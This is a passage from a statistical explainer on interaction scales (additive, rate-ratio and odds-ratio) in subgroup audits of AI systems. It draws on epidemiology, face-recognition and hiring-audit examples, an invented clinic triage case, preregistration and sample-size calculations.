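| Multiplying ratios of miss rates | 10.0% | Better than predicted |

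The ratio measure reverses because the same 2-point change doubles a 2% miss rate but barely alters a 98% catch rate. Multiplying catch-rate ratios therefore gives almost the same result as adding the percentage-point changes.

Additive interaction doesn't have this problem. Switching from misses to catches changes it from +0.02 to −0.02, but both mean 2 percentage points more misses than predicted. The odds-ratio interaction changes from 0.92 to its reciprocal, 1.09, and both mean the combination does slightly better than predicted. An evaluator who reports a rate-ratio interaction has to state whether it refers to failures or successes, and a reader comparing two audits has to check that both use the same one.

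### What a product term in a regression means

Researchers usually estimate interaction with a regression, an equation that predicts the failure rate from the traits. Let *g* be 1 for second-language messages and 0 for others, and let *e* be 1 for voice messages and 0 for typed ones. The equation is

*f*(failure rate) = *c*0 + *c*1 *g* + *c*2 *e* + *c*3 *ge*.

The product *ge* equals 1 only when a message has both traits, so its coefficient, *c*3, measures interaction. The link function, *f*, determines the scale.

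| Model | *f* | *c*3 for the clinic | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | The rate itself | +0.020 | Additive interaction |
| Log-linear | Logarithm of the rate | −0.105 | Rate-ratio interaction, since e^(−0.105) = 0.90 |
| Logistic | Logarithm of the odds | −0.083 | Odds-ratio interaction, since e^(−0.083) = 0.92 |

All three models fit the four cells perfectly, but the interaction coefficient is positive on the difference scale and negative on the ratio and odds scales. Someone who read only the logistic output could easily report that the combination brings no extra harm, even though its effect is 2 points larger than the sum of the separate effects.

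The logistic model is still the usual choice, mainly because it is convenient, VanderWeele and Knol think. Linear and log-linear models often fail to fit once they include other variables, such as message length, because nothing keeps their predictions between 0% and 100%. Logistic models avoid this problem, and standard software prints the product term with its confidence interval. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies from leading epidemiology journals in which 61% assessed interaction but only one study reported an additive measure.

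A researcher can convert logistic coefficients into an approximate RERI by replacing the rate ratios with odds ratios:

RERI ≈ e^(*c*1 + *c*2 + *c*3) − e^(*c*1) − e^(*c*2) + 1.

For the clinic, this gives 4.85 − 2.04 − 2.58 + 1, or 1.23, but the true value is 1.0. The approximation requires failures to be rare in every cell, and researchers often take 10% as the limit. The clinic meets that condition, but the result is still almost a quarter too high.

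When failures are common, approximating RERI from odds ratios can even give the wrong sign. Suppose a system fails on 20% of cases with neither trait, 50% with only one and 75% with both. The additive interaction is −5 points, so the system fails less often on cases with both traits than addition predicts. The odds ratios are 4, 4 and 12, which give an approximate RERI of +5. Failure rates this high are normal on hard AI benchmarks, so the approximation is riskier there than for rare diseases.

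An evaluator who has all the cases, including successes, doesn't need the approximation. The fitted logistic model gives the odds for each cell. Dividing the odds by 1 plus the odds gives the cell's rate, and the evaluator can then apply the additive formula to the rates. If the model includes other variables, the evaluator can predict a rate for every message under each of the four trait combinations, average the predictions for each combination, and use the same formula on the four averages. VanderWeele and Knol also describe alternatives for common outcomes, including a modified Poisson regression that estimates rate ratios directly.

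### Three or more traits

With a third trait, the evaluator has to separate the interaction among all three traits from the interactions between each pair. Suppose the clinic's original rates apply to messages sent during the day, and the system performs somewhat worse at night.

| Miss rate | Neither other trait | Second language only | Voice only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 2% | 4% | 5% | 9% |
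| Night | 3% | 5% | 7% | 16% |

Second-language voice messages sent at night have a miss rate 14 points above the reference group's. The separate effects of language (2 points), voice (3) and night (1) account for 6 of these, which leaves a total interaction of 8 points. Katsoulis and colleagues split such a total into an interaction for each pair of traits, measured with the third trait absent, and a remainder that belongs to all three. Here the pairs contribute:

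- 2 points for language and voice, by day (9 − 4 − 5 + 2)
- 0 points for language and night, when typed (5 − 4 − 3 + 2)
- 1 point for voice and night, for first-language speakers (7 − 5 − 3 + 2).

The remaining 5 points are the three-way interaction. The evaluator can also calculate it as the change in a two-way interaction. The interaction between language and voice is 2 points during the day and 7 at night (16 − 5 − 7 + 3), a difference of 5. The result is the same whichever pair the evaluator starts with.

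Katsoulis and colleagues work in relative risks, so their figures are these rates divided by the reference group's rate. Their formulas are:

Total RERI = RR111 − RR100 − RR010 − RR001 + 2

Three-way RERI = RR111 − RR110 − RR101 − RR011 + RR100 + RR010 + RR001 − 1.

For the clinic, the total is 4.0 and the three-way part is 2.5. The second formula extends to any number of traits. It starts with the cell that has every trait, subtracts the cells that lack one trait, adds those that lack two, and continues with alternating signs.

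Large interactions can cancel, leaving a total near zero. Katsoulis and colleagues found partial cancelling when they applied the method to 15,903 Greek women and three risk factors for death: smoking, obesity and low adherence to a Mediterranean diet. Each pair of factors had a negative interaction when the third was absent (between −0.23 and −0.30), but the three-way interaction was +1.98, so the total was +1.20. The confidence interval for the total ran from −0.43 to 2.82, even though 1,204 of the women died. Few AI audits record that many failures, and a three-way interaction combines the sampling errors of eight cells, so most audits will probably estimate it imprecisely.

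### Scale dependence in audits of face software

The interactions in the audit of face classifiers that Kong discusses depend heavily on the scale. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested the three products in April and May 2017 on official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. They classified the members by skin type rather than race because racial categories vary between countries and cover many skin tones.

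| Error rate | Lighter men | Lighter women | Darker men | Darker women | Additive interaction | Rate-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 0.3% | 7.1% | 12.0% | 34.7% | +15.9 points | 0.12 |
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 20.8% | +13.1 points | Undefined |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 34.5% | +28.6 points | 6.6 |

(The interactions are recalculated from the published rates, with lighter men as the reference group.)

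For IBM, addition predicts an error rate of 18.8% for darker women, and the observed rate is nearly twice that. Multiplication predicts 12.0 × 7.1 / 0.3, or 284%, so on the ratio scale even a 100% error rate for darker women would have been better than predicted. Using accuracy instead of error reverses this result. Multiplying the accuracy ratios predicts 82.0% accuracy for darker women, but the observed accuracy is only 65.3%.

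Much of the instability in the rate ratios comes from their denominator, the error rate for lighter men, which is based on very few mistakes. The group sizes in the paper imply about 385 lighter men, so IBM's 0.3% is about one mistake. A second mistake would have roughly doubled the rate-ratio interaction, from 0.11 to 0.21 when calculated from whole counts, while the additive interaction would have moved from 15.9 to 16.2 points. The ratio measure would have reached 1 with about ten mistakes. Microsoft made no mistakes on lighter men, so its rate ratios would require division by zero. Face++ had a higher error rate for darker skin among women and a slightly lower one among men, but the difference among men is about 2 errors in 318 against 3 in 385, which is no evidence of a crossover, where the effect of skin type reverses between women and men.

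Buolamwini and Gebru worried that the European photographs were of better quality, so they repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were more uniform. In that group, Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of darker women and nobody else. The whole gap was interaction, because neither darker skin nor being a woman raised the error rate on its own.

All three companies soon released new versions, and by August 2018 IBM's error rate for darker women on the same photographs had halved to about 17%. Later audits have examined matching a face against a police database, a task with more direct consequences. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) tested the Cognitec software that British police use to search about 19 million custody photographs. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers among some 180,000 police photographs and measured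 how often the software returned a false match for someone whose photograph was not among them. This rate depends on the threshold, the minimum similarity score for a match.

| Threshold | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Additive interaction | Rate-ratio interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 9.9% | +9.4 points | Undefined |
| 0.75 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.2% | 38.5% | +30.7 points | 3.1 |
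| 0.70 | 8.4% | 14.9% | 26.8% | 71.6% | +38.3 points | 1.5 |

At thresholds of 0.75 and 0.70, Black women have more false matches than the separate effects predict on both scales, so there is a harmful interaction whichever scale is used. However, its trend depends on the scale, because lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 increases the additive interaction but halves the rate-ratio interaction. At 0.80, the false-match rate for Black women is about 99 times the rate for white women, but this ratio is very unreliable because the laboratory's standard error for white women is as large as their rate.

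At the same threshold, Asian men had more false matches than Asian women (5.3% against 3.0%), the reverse of the pattern among Black volunteers. The difference between Asian men and women was not statistically significant, and at a threshold of 0.75, Asian women had more false matches.

The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) announced that the government had bought a replacement algorithm. According to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*, the National Physical Laboratory found no false matches in any group when it tested the new software at certain thresholds. When errors are this rare, there is very little data for calculating interaction. The laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covered software that scans crowds for people on a watchlist. At a threshold that some police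 deployments have used, only three volunteers set off a false alert: an Asian man, a Black woman and a Black man. Because no white volunteers did, the rate-ratio interaction between being Black and being a woman is undefined, and the additive interaction depends on false alerts from only two people. At lower thresholds, where false alerts were more common, the laboratory found statistically significant differences between groups defined by gender and ethnicity.

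## Choosing a scale for the decision at hand

In the 1970s, epidemiologists argued over which scale shows that two causes really interact. Much of the disagreement came from using one word for several things. Rothman, Greenland and Walker (1980), in *Concepts of Interaction*, separated four meanings:

- Statistical interaction means that a regression needs a product term to fit the data.
- Biologic interaction means that two causes depend on each other in producing a disease.
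- Public-health interaction means that the number of cases an intervention prevents depends on whether people also have the other exposure.
- Interaction in individual decisions means that the risk a person takes on with one exposure depends on whether that person already has the other.

For public-health and individual decisions, Rothman and colleagues argued for adding differences in risk, because the consequences of such a decision depend on how many cases it causes or prevents. In the clinic, dictating an urgent message instead of typing it raises the chance of a miss by 5 percentage points for a second-language speaker and by 3 for a first-language speaker. A patient deciding whether to dictate or type would want those figures rather than a ratio.

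VanderWeele and Knol also credit Blot and Day (1979) and Saracci (1980) with the public-health argument, which became largely accepted. Thompson (2023), in *Choosing Statistical Models to Assess Biological Interaction as a Departure from Additivity*, quotes a 2007 reporting guideline for observational studies that described a "consensus that the additive scale, which uses absolute risks, is more appropriate" for public-health and clinical decisions. Berrington de González and Cox wrote more cautiously that the probability scale may be preferable from a public-health perspective.

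### Asbestos and smoking

The standard example concerns lung cancer. VanderWeele and Knol take the risks below from a 1986 study by Hilt and colleagues. The last two columns compare people with and without asbestos exposure.

| | No asbestos | Asbestos | Extra cases per 1,000 people | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-smokers | 0.11% | 0.67% | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.50% | 35.5 | 4.7 |

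Suppose a health authority can afford to remove asbestos from the homes of 1,000 people, and that doing so lowers their cancer risk to that of unexposed people. Removal would prevent about 36 cancers if all 1,000 were smokers and about 6 if none were. An official who used the risk ratios would start with the non-smokers, whose ratio is higher only because their risk without asbestos is lower. The additive interaction is +3.0 percentage points, while the rate-ratio interaction is below 1, at 0.78.

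A ratio can also mislead when it is the same in both groups. Oral contraceptives multiply the risk of a blood clot in a vein by a similar factor whether or not a woman carries factor V Leiden, a mutation that promotes clotting. But carriers start with about seven times the risk, so contraceptives add about seven times as many clots per woman among carriers. VanderWeele and Knol warn that a reader might conclude from the similar ratios that the mutation doesn't matter when choosing a contraceptive.

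### Which repair prevents the most failures?

The clinic's voice messages follow the asbestos pattern. Voice transcription multiplies the miss rate by 2.5 for first-language speakers and 2.25 for second-language speakers, but it adds 3 percentage points for the first group and 5 for the second. The table shows what the clinic would gain across its 10,000 urgent messages if a repair completely removed the effect of one trait.

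| Repair | Messages affected | Misses avoided | Misses avoided per 1,000 affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better transcription of first-language speech | 800 | 24 | 30 |
| Better transcription of second-language speech | 200 | 10 | 50 |
| Better handling of second-language typing | 2,000 | 40 | 20 |
| Better handling of second-language wording in transcripts | 200 | 8 | 40 |

If the remedy is a nurse who listens to recordings, each message costs about the same to review, and the nurse should start with second-language speakers. The asbestos argument likewise depends on each person helped using up some of a limited supply of money or doses. The cost of a software repair often doesn't depend on how many people it helps. If retraining the transcription software costs the same for either group, the clinic would avoid 24 misses by improving it for first-language speakers and only 10 by improving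 it for second-language speakers.

Counting total misses therefore favours large groups and is open to the same objection as weighting a fairness metric by a group's share of the population. A clinic that wants to help its worst-served patients first has a reason to choose the repair that prevents fewer misses in total. It should make that choice openly, because no interaction scale determines which patients to help first.

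The clinic can compare repairs without first finding an interaction. Better handling of second-language text and transcripts would avoid 48 misses in total, and better transcription would avoid 34. If the smallest cell's miss rate were 7%, the rate expected if the two effects simply added, these totals would be 44 and 30, and the first repair would still avoid more misses.

Interaction matters when the clinic adds up the benefits of several repairs. Making both repairs would bring every cell down to 2% and avoid 78 misses, but the numbers avoided by each repair alone add up to 82. The 4 extra misses equal the 2-point additive interaction multiplied by the 200 messages in the smallest cell. Either repair alone would avoid them, so the sum counts them twice.

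Some repairs remove a fixed share of failures instead of the effect of a trait. A second model that catches half the misses in every cell would prevent 45 misses per thousand second-language voice messages and 10 per thousand messages in the reference group. Its benefit is proportional to the miss rate, so the evaluator can rank the cells by that rate alone.

### Failures that need both traits

Another argument for the additive scale is that it can reveal causes acting together. This argument rests on a model that Rothman proposed in 1976 and that *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) also uses. In this model, a sufficient cause is a set of conditions that together produce the disease, and each condition is a component cause. One smoker may get lung cancer through a set that includes smoking but not asbestos, while another gets it through a set that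 includes both.

In the simplest version, neither exposure ever prevents cancer, and nobody would get cancer from each exposure separately. The asbestos data then imply that, of 10,000 people with both exposures, 450 get lung cancer:

- 11 would get it without either exposure.
- 56 get it because of asbestos alone.
- 84 get it because of smoking alone.
- 299 get it only because they have both exposures.

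Without smoking, this group would have 383 fewer cases (85%), and without asbestos it would have 355 fewer (79%). The percentages add up to more than 100% because removing either exposure prevents the 299 joint cases. In this model, the effect of smoking varies between populations because it depends on how common the other components are. Smoking adds 84 cases per 10,000 people where nobody has been exposed to asbestos and 383 where everyone has.

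Greenland (1993) explains in *Basic Problems in Interaction Assessment* that if the joint effect of harmful exposures on risk exceeds the sum of their separate effects, the exposures must act together in at least some people. However, exposures can also act together in some people without making the total effect more than additive.

Two invented messages show why. The system misses the first if it has either trait, and the second only if it has both. Across the pair, the miss rate is 0% with neither trait, 50% with either one alone and 100% with both, so the effects add up exactly even though the second message needs both traits to fail. A different pair, in which one message fails whenever its wording is second-language and the other whenever it arrives by voice, gives the same four rates with no joint action.

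An evaluator can still calculate a minimum if the messages in the four cells are otherwise comparable. The system misses 9% of messages that have both traits. At most 4% + 5% of these messages would be missed with only one of the traits, so the share missed only when both are present is at least 9% − 4% − 5%, or zero. If neither trait ever prevents a miss, the minimum rises to 2%, because the 2% missed without either trait are included in both the 4% and the 5%, and the first calculation subtracts them twice. For asbestos and smoking, the minimum is about 3% with or without this assumption, so the conclusion depends much less on it.

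### What the rates reveal about mechanism

Clayton (2012), in *Link Functions in Multi-Locus Genetic Models*, shows which scale fits each mechanism. If two causes act independently and either is enough to produce the disease, a person stays healthy only by escaping both, so the chances of escaping multiply. When the risks are small, this is almost the same as adding them. For the clinic, the first rule means multiplying ratios of catch rates, which predicts a miss rate of 6.9%. If the disease requires both causes, the risks multiply instead.

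For a rare disease, a logistic model with no product term is close to multiplying risks. By Clayton's argument, risks multiply when the disease needs both genes, and Clayton calls the model "quite strongly epistatic", using the geneticists' term for genes that act jointly. Yet many geneticists describe the same model as one without interaction between genes, because the risks multiply.

Clayton also describes a threshold mechanism, in which each cause adds to a hidden liability and disease follows once the total is high enough. Many AI classifiers work much like this. Suppose the clinic's system gives each message an urgency score and misses an urgent one if the score falls below a cut-off. Suppose too that the scores of urgent messages follow a bell curve:

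1. For first-language typed messages, a 2% miss rate puts the cut-off 2.05 standard deviations below the average score.
2. Second-language wording lowers the average by 0.30 standard deviations, which produces the 4% miss rate.
3. Voice transcription lowers it by 0.41, which produces the 5% miss rate.
4. Together they lower it by 0.71, so the cut-off is now 1.34 standard deviations below the average, and 9.0% of the curve lies below it.

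That is the clinic's observed rate. The 2-point additive interaction could therefore arise without any special problem with accented speech, because two fixed penalties push more messages below the same cut-off. The engineer might do better to move the cut-off than to retrain the transcription software. The engineer cannot tell from the four rates alone which explanation is right. Greenland makes the same general point about disease, where different mechanisms can predict identical patterns.

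AI evaluators have an advantage here over epidemiologists. By Greenland's definition, two exposures act jointly in a person who would have stayed healthy if either had been absent. Nobody can observe the same person with and without a lifetime of smoking, but an evaluator can run four versions of the same message through the system and count the messages that fail only when both traits are present. If the system's answers vary at random, the evaluator has to run each version several times. The versions also have to match in other respects, which is hard with language because someone who rewrites a second-language message in fluent English may also make the symptoms clearer.

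### The case for ratios

Ratios are practical because logistic models are easy to fit and odds ratios still work when the evaluator has sampled failures and successes at different rates. Suppose the clinic keeps every miss but only one catch in ten. The reference group then has 140 misses to 686 catches instead of 6,860, so its odds of a miss look ten times too high. The odds in the other cells are too high by the same factor, which cancels in the odds ratio. Differences in failure rates are wrong unless the evaluator knows the sampling rates and corrects for them. That correction is hard to make with public collections of AI incidents, which rarely record how often people used the system without trouble.

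Ratios can also help trace a cause. VanderWeele and Knol recount an argument that goes back to Cornfield and colleagues (1959), who found that smoking was much more strongly related to lung cancer than to other diseases on the relative scale, but that the relations looked similar on the absolute scale. An engineer might prefer ratios for the same reason. A trait that raises one type of error from 0.1% to 2% and another from 20% to 22% adds about the same number of each, but the twentyfold rise is a better clue to what went wrong.

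The most important claim for ratios is that they vary less between populations. VanderWeele and Knol report several surveys of meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier trials. In one, by Engels and colleagues (2000), a test for variation between trials gave a smaller p-value for risk differences than for odds ratios in 107 of 125 meta-analyses. At the 10% level, 47% of the meta-analyses showed significant variation in risk differences and 35% in odds ratios. Larger and smaller surveys found the same tendency.

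A smaller p-value on one scale may only mean that the test has more power on that scale. In *Is the risk difference really a more heterogeneous measure?*, Shrier, Poole and Vanderweele simulated trials with 75 people per treatment group. In one population, the treatment did nothing, and 20.6% of patients had the outcome with or without it. In the other, it raised the remission rate from 27% to 46%. The treatment effect differs between the two populations on any scale, but the test detected the variation in 47% of cases using risk differences and in 35% using odds ratios, the same percentages as in the survey. With other numbers, the test detects the variation more often using odds ratios.

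The simulation shows only that power could explain the survey's results. *Empirical comparisons of heterogeneity magnitudes of the risk difference, relative risk* (Zhao, Slate and colleagues, 2022) examined both the amount of variation and the test results in 64,929 meta-analyses from the Cochrane Library, a large collection of medical reviews. Its main measure, I², estimates the percentage of the variation between trials that sampling error cannot explain. I² was higher for risk differences than for the ratio measures in about 40% of the meta-analyses, and lower in 10–15%.

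This does not fully avoid the problem, because I² rises with sample size even if the true variation stays the same. Zhao and colleagues also divided the variation between trials by the average effect, a measure without that flaw, and it was also generally larger for risk differences. But this measure grows rapidly when the average effect is near zero. They offer the results only as supporting evidence, which seems right. Ratios probably vary somewhat less across medical trials, but nobody has established by how much.

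Researchers also disagree about whether theory favours ratios. Schmidt, Dudbridge and Groenwold (2018) accept the explanation based on power but object that it leaves out the theoretical grounds for expecting odds ratios to vary less. Wang (2022) argues in *On the homogeneity of measures for binary associations* that such reasoning confuses stability with a different property, which is that any odds ratio is mathematically possible at any starting risk between 0% and 100%. Risk differences lack this property, since a risk of 2% cannot fall by 5 percentage points. The property makes the odds ratio convenient for modelling, but it is no reason to expect real effects to have the same odds ratio everywhere.

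### Predicting failures in a new setting

AI evaluators need a stable measure because they use test results to predict performance in deployment, where failures may be much more common. At the original clinic, the system missed 2% of typed messages and 5% of voice messages from first-language speakers. Suppose another clinic adopts the system and finds that it misses 10% of first-language typed messages. The evaluator wants to predict the miss rate for first-language voice messages there before collecting any. Each row assumes that a different measure of the voice effect stays the same.

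| What stays the same | Predicted miss rate for first-language voice messages |
|---|---|
| Ratio of catch rates | 12.8% |
| Difference in miss rates | 13.0% |
| Drop in the urgency score, with a fixed cut-off | 19.1% |
| Odds ratio | 22.3% |
| Ratio of miss rates | 25.0% |

The highest prediction is almost twice the lowest, so the choice could decide whether the new clinic allows voice messages at all.

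In *Risk ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2023) largely favour the difference as the easiest measure to carry over to another population. A population's average difference is the average of its subgroups' differences, weighted by subgroup size. In the original clinic, where four in five voice messages come from first-language speakers, voice adds 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4 points on average. At a clinic where half do, it would add 4 points if the subgroup differences stayed the same. To carry the difference over, the evaluator has to adjust only for characteristics that change its size and are not equally common at both sites. Other measures generally require adjusting for everything that predicts failure and differs between the sites.

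For yes-or-no outcomes such as a miss, Colnet and colleagues' result holds only for some starting risks, and their examples suggest looking at the mechanism. In one example, which resembles Russian roulette, a treatment kills one person in six regardless of health. It adds fewer deaths in a sick population, where some of the people it kills would have died anyway, but it multiplies the survival rate by 5/6 in any population. Colnet and colleagues conclude that in this type of model, the ratio of survival rates suits harmful effects and the ratio of risks suits beneficial ones. In a set of blood-pressure trials, for example, treatment multiplied the risk of stroke by 0.6 in both lower-risk and higher-risk patients, although it prevented 6 strokes per thousand people in the lower-risk group and 80 in the higher-risk group.

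For the clinic, this reasoning supports using a ratio of catch rates for the trait and a ratio of miss rates for the repair. If transcription garbles about 3% of messages beyond recognition, it multiplies the catch rate by about 0.97 at any site, and 12.8% is the best prediction. A second reader who finds half of all missed messages multiplies the miss rate by 0.5. If the system instead applies a cut-off to a score, neither ratio will stay constant.

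The National Physical Laboratory's tests of police face-matching software provide a small check using real AI data. Lowering the similarity threshold from 0.75 to 0.70 made false matches much more common among both white and Black volunteers. The table, recalculated from the laboratory's rates, shows how the gap between Black and white volunteers of the same gender changed.

| Black compared with white volunteers | Threshold 0.75 | Threshold 0.70 |
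|---|---|---|
| Men: difference | 4.6 points | 18.4 points |
| Men: rate ratio | 3.9 | 3.2 |
| Men: odds ratio | 4.1 | 4.0 |
| Women: difference | 35.3 points | 56.7 points |
| Women: rate ratio | 12.0 | 4.8 |
| Women: odds ratio | 18.9 | 14.4 |

The odds ratio changed least for both men and women. Assuming a constant difference would have led to a predicted false-match rate of 13.0% for Black men at the lower threshold, less than half the actual 26.8%. This comparison covers only one product and one change of setting, with the same volunteers throughout, so it is weak evidence about a move to a new population. An evaluator with results from several sites or datasets can make the same comparison and use the most stable measure to predict results for the next site or dataset.

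### When a rule fixes the scale

Employment rules in the United States use ratios. The four-fifths rule, which is the 80% rule that Foulds and colleagues started from, comes from the federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures of 1978. Agencies generally treat a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it. Under the guidelines, a smaller gap can also count if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if it is based on small numbers.

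Because the rule uses the ratio of selection rates, a small gap can fail when selection is rare, and a large gap can pass when selection is common. A hiring tool that advances 5% of one group and 3.5% of another has a ratio of 0.70 and fails, although the gap is 1.5 percentage points. A tool that advances 90% and 73% has a ratio of 0.81 and passes, although the gap is 17 points and members of the second group are rejected 2.7 times as often.

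The federal rule may not last. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the Uniform Guidelines.

Withdrawing them would not change New York City's Local Law 144, which has its own ratio. The law, enforced since July 2023, requires employers who use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion to get a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor and publish a summary. The auditor divides each category's selection rate by that of the most selected category. For tools that give scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each category that scores above the median. The law requires these impact ratios for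 sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, but sets no pass mark.

Comparing combinations of traits can reveal a gap that comparing one trait at a time misses. Suppose a tool selects 40% of white men, 34% of white women, 34% of Black men and 28% of Black women, with equal numbers in each group. Women's overall rate is 31% and men's is 37%, a ratio of 0.84, and the ratio of Black to white applicants' rates is the same. The ratio of Black women's rate to white men's is 0.70. An employer who applied the four-fifths threshold to sex and race separately would flag no group, but applying it to the combined groups would flag Black women. This gap involves no additive interaction, because being a woman and being Black each lower the rate by 6 points and together lower it by 12.

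The city's rules let an auditor leave a category out of the ratio calculation if it makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids very noisy ratios, but it can also remove the rare combinations that an intersectional audit is meant to examine. Under the same rule, the clinic's smallest cell would only just remain, because it has exactly 2% of the messages.

An employer has to report the required ratio, but it can use other measures for its own decisions. The same applies to any evaluator who makes several decisions from one set of results.

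| Decision | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Whether the system is safe enough for a subgroup | The subgroup's failure rate |
| Who should get a safeguard that costs the same for every case | Failures avoided per thousand cases |
| Which one-off repair to make | Total failures avoided, with a separate check on the worst-served group |
| Whether the benefits of two repairs overlap | Additive interaction |
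| Whether some failures need both traits | Results for the same input with neither, either and both traits; otherwise additive interaction, as partial evidence |
| Where to look for the cause of an unusual error | Ratio of failure rates |
| What to expect at a new site | The measure that has varied least across earlier sites or datasets |
| How groups compare when failures and successes have unknown sampling rates | Odds ratio |
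| Whether a hiring tool's audit meets Local Law 144 | Ratio of selection rates, or of the shares scoring above the median |

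## Setting the subgroups and the sample size in advance

After choosing a measure, the evaluator decides which subgroups to compare and how many cases to collect in each. These choices depend on each other because each added trait divides the same data into smaller subgroups.

### How quickly the list grows

With *k* two-valued traits, there are 2^*k* cells and 3^*k* − 1 subgroups, which gives the earlier figure of 26 subgroups for three traits. *Intersectional Fairness* (Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama, 2023) derives a count of 3^*k*, which includes the whole dataset as a subgroup.

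| Two-valued traits | Cells | Subgroups | Average cell if the clinic has 10,000 urgent messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 8 | 26 | 1,250 |
| 5 | 32 | 242 | About 310 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,048 | About 10 |

Small cells produce large differences by chance. Filippi and colleagues showed that if a system treats everyone identically and the cells are equal in size, the variance of the measured rates doubles with each added trait. If the clinic's system missed 2.8% of urgent messages in every cell, the rates measured with two traits would typically be within about a third of a percentage point of 2.8%. With ten traits, about three-quarters of the cells would show no misses, and most of the others would show a miss rate of around 10%.

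Traits with more than two values make the list of subgroups even longer. In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) imagine a European audit that covers three two-valued traits, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities or localities. That makes 2,592 cells, without counting age. Including the broader subgroups brings the total to 14,039.

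### Choosing traits, cut-points and depth

An evaluator can test every recorded trait and correct for the number of tests, or choose in advance the few traits likely to matter. VanderWeele and Knol note that researchers often advocate the second approach, guided by knowledge of the subject. For the clinic, this means asking what could cause the system to miss an urgent message. Transcription software may garble accented speech, which is a reason to combine language with input method. Time of day is worth including if a different version of the system runs overnight. The evaluator would leave out a trait such as the patient's handedness unless someone can explain how it would affect a message.

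An audit can be falsely reassuring if its list of traits leaves out the relevant one. In *KAISEN*, Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026) built synthetic patient data in which they knew the cause of every disparity, then tried to make their own audit procedure fail. The procedure's diagnostic step classified the cause correctly in all 144 controlled cases. When they gave it the wrong columns of data, it recognised none of the 48 cases in which the model was responsible for the disparity, and nothing in the output showed that it had failed. They warn that when an audit finds no disparity, it can mean that none exists, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the subgroup was too small.

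Continuous traits such as age or fluency need cut-points that should come from outside the test results. For fluency, the clinic could use an existing language-test level. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, jokes about a researcher who gets a p-value of 0.14, then splits the sample at the median of the fathers' ages and gets 0.048. Someone who tries several cut-points and reports only the best one has shown the reader just one of the several tests they ran.

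Depth is the number of traits that a subgroup's description may combine, and limiting it shortens the list of subgroups. Ten two-valued traits define 20 single-trait subgroups and 180 pairs, so an evaluator who stops at pairs has 200 subgroups instead of the 59,048 possible across all depths. Adding every combination of three traits brings the number to 1,160. But failure rates that are equal at one depth can still differ in deeper combinations. A reasonable compromise is to test all pairs and add a deeper combination only where a suspected mechanism involves all of its traits.

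The evaluator should write the list down before seeing any results, because AI tests are quick and cheap to repeat. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, points out that the need to recruit people limits how many versions of an experiment a psychologist can try, whereas another run of a language model takes seconds and costs pennies. Vaccaro tested language models for anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull an estimate towards it, in 2,430 versions of one experiment that differed in such things as the model, the system prompt and the treatment of outliers. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have picked a version to support almost any conclusion.

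Vaccaro's remedy is preregistration, a public commitment to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting data. For a subgroup audit, the plan would contain the traits, cut-points and depth of intersection, the measure and its scale, the tolerance, the exact prompts and model version, and a rule for handling refusals. Vaccaro also wants researchers to disclose their pilot tests, since they may have chosen a prompt because it gave the expected result. The evaluator can still report a pattern that was not in the plan, but as a hypothesis to test on new data.

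A plan is most convincing when it was written before anyone could have seen the results. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested 14 existing models, registered its protocol on 25 March 2026 and then applied it to six models released later. The reporting template in *Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a question about whether an evaluation's developers publicly registered its design before building it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends naming meaningful subgroups in advance and acknowledging when a study is too small to examine them.

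### How many cases each comparison needs

A case counts towards the sample only if the system could have made the error on it. If one message in ten is urgent, the clinic has to collect about 1,600 messages in a cell to get 160 urgent ones.

For equal cells, the number of cases needed per cell is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V* / *d*²,

where *d* is the size of the effect and *V* measures how much chance variation the cells contribute. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level, since an estimate has to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to count as a finding. (The standard error is the typical size of the sampling error.) If the true effect were exactly that large, only half of all samples would pass. Another 0.84 standard errors raises the share to 80%.

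For a difference between rates, *V* is the sum of *p*(1 − *p*) over the cells in the comparison. For the gap between the clinic's 9% and 2% cells, *V* is 0.0819 + 0.0196 = 0.1015 and *d* is 0.07, so *n* is 7.85 × 0.1015 / 0.0049, or about 160. For a rate-ratio interaction, *d* is the logarithm of the interaction and *V* is the sum of (1 − *p*)/*p* over all four cells.

| Effect to detect | *d* | *V* | Cases per cell | Cases per cell, corrected for 100 tests |
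|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7-point gap | 0.07 | 0.1015 | 160 | 390 |
| Additive interaction of 2 points | 0.02 | 0.1874 | 3,700 | 8,800 |
| Rate-ratio interaction of 0.90 | 0.105 | 102.1 | 72,000 | 172,000 |

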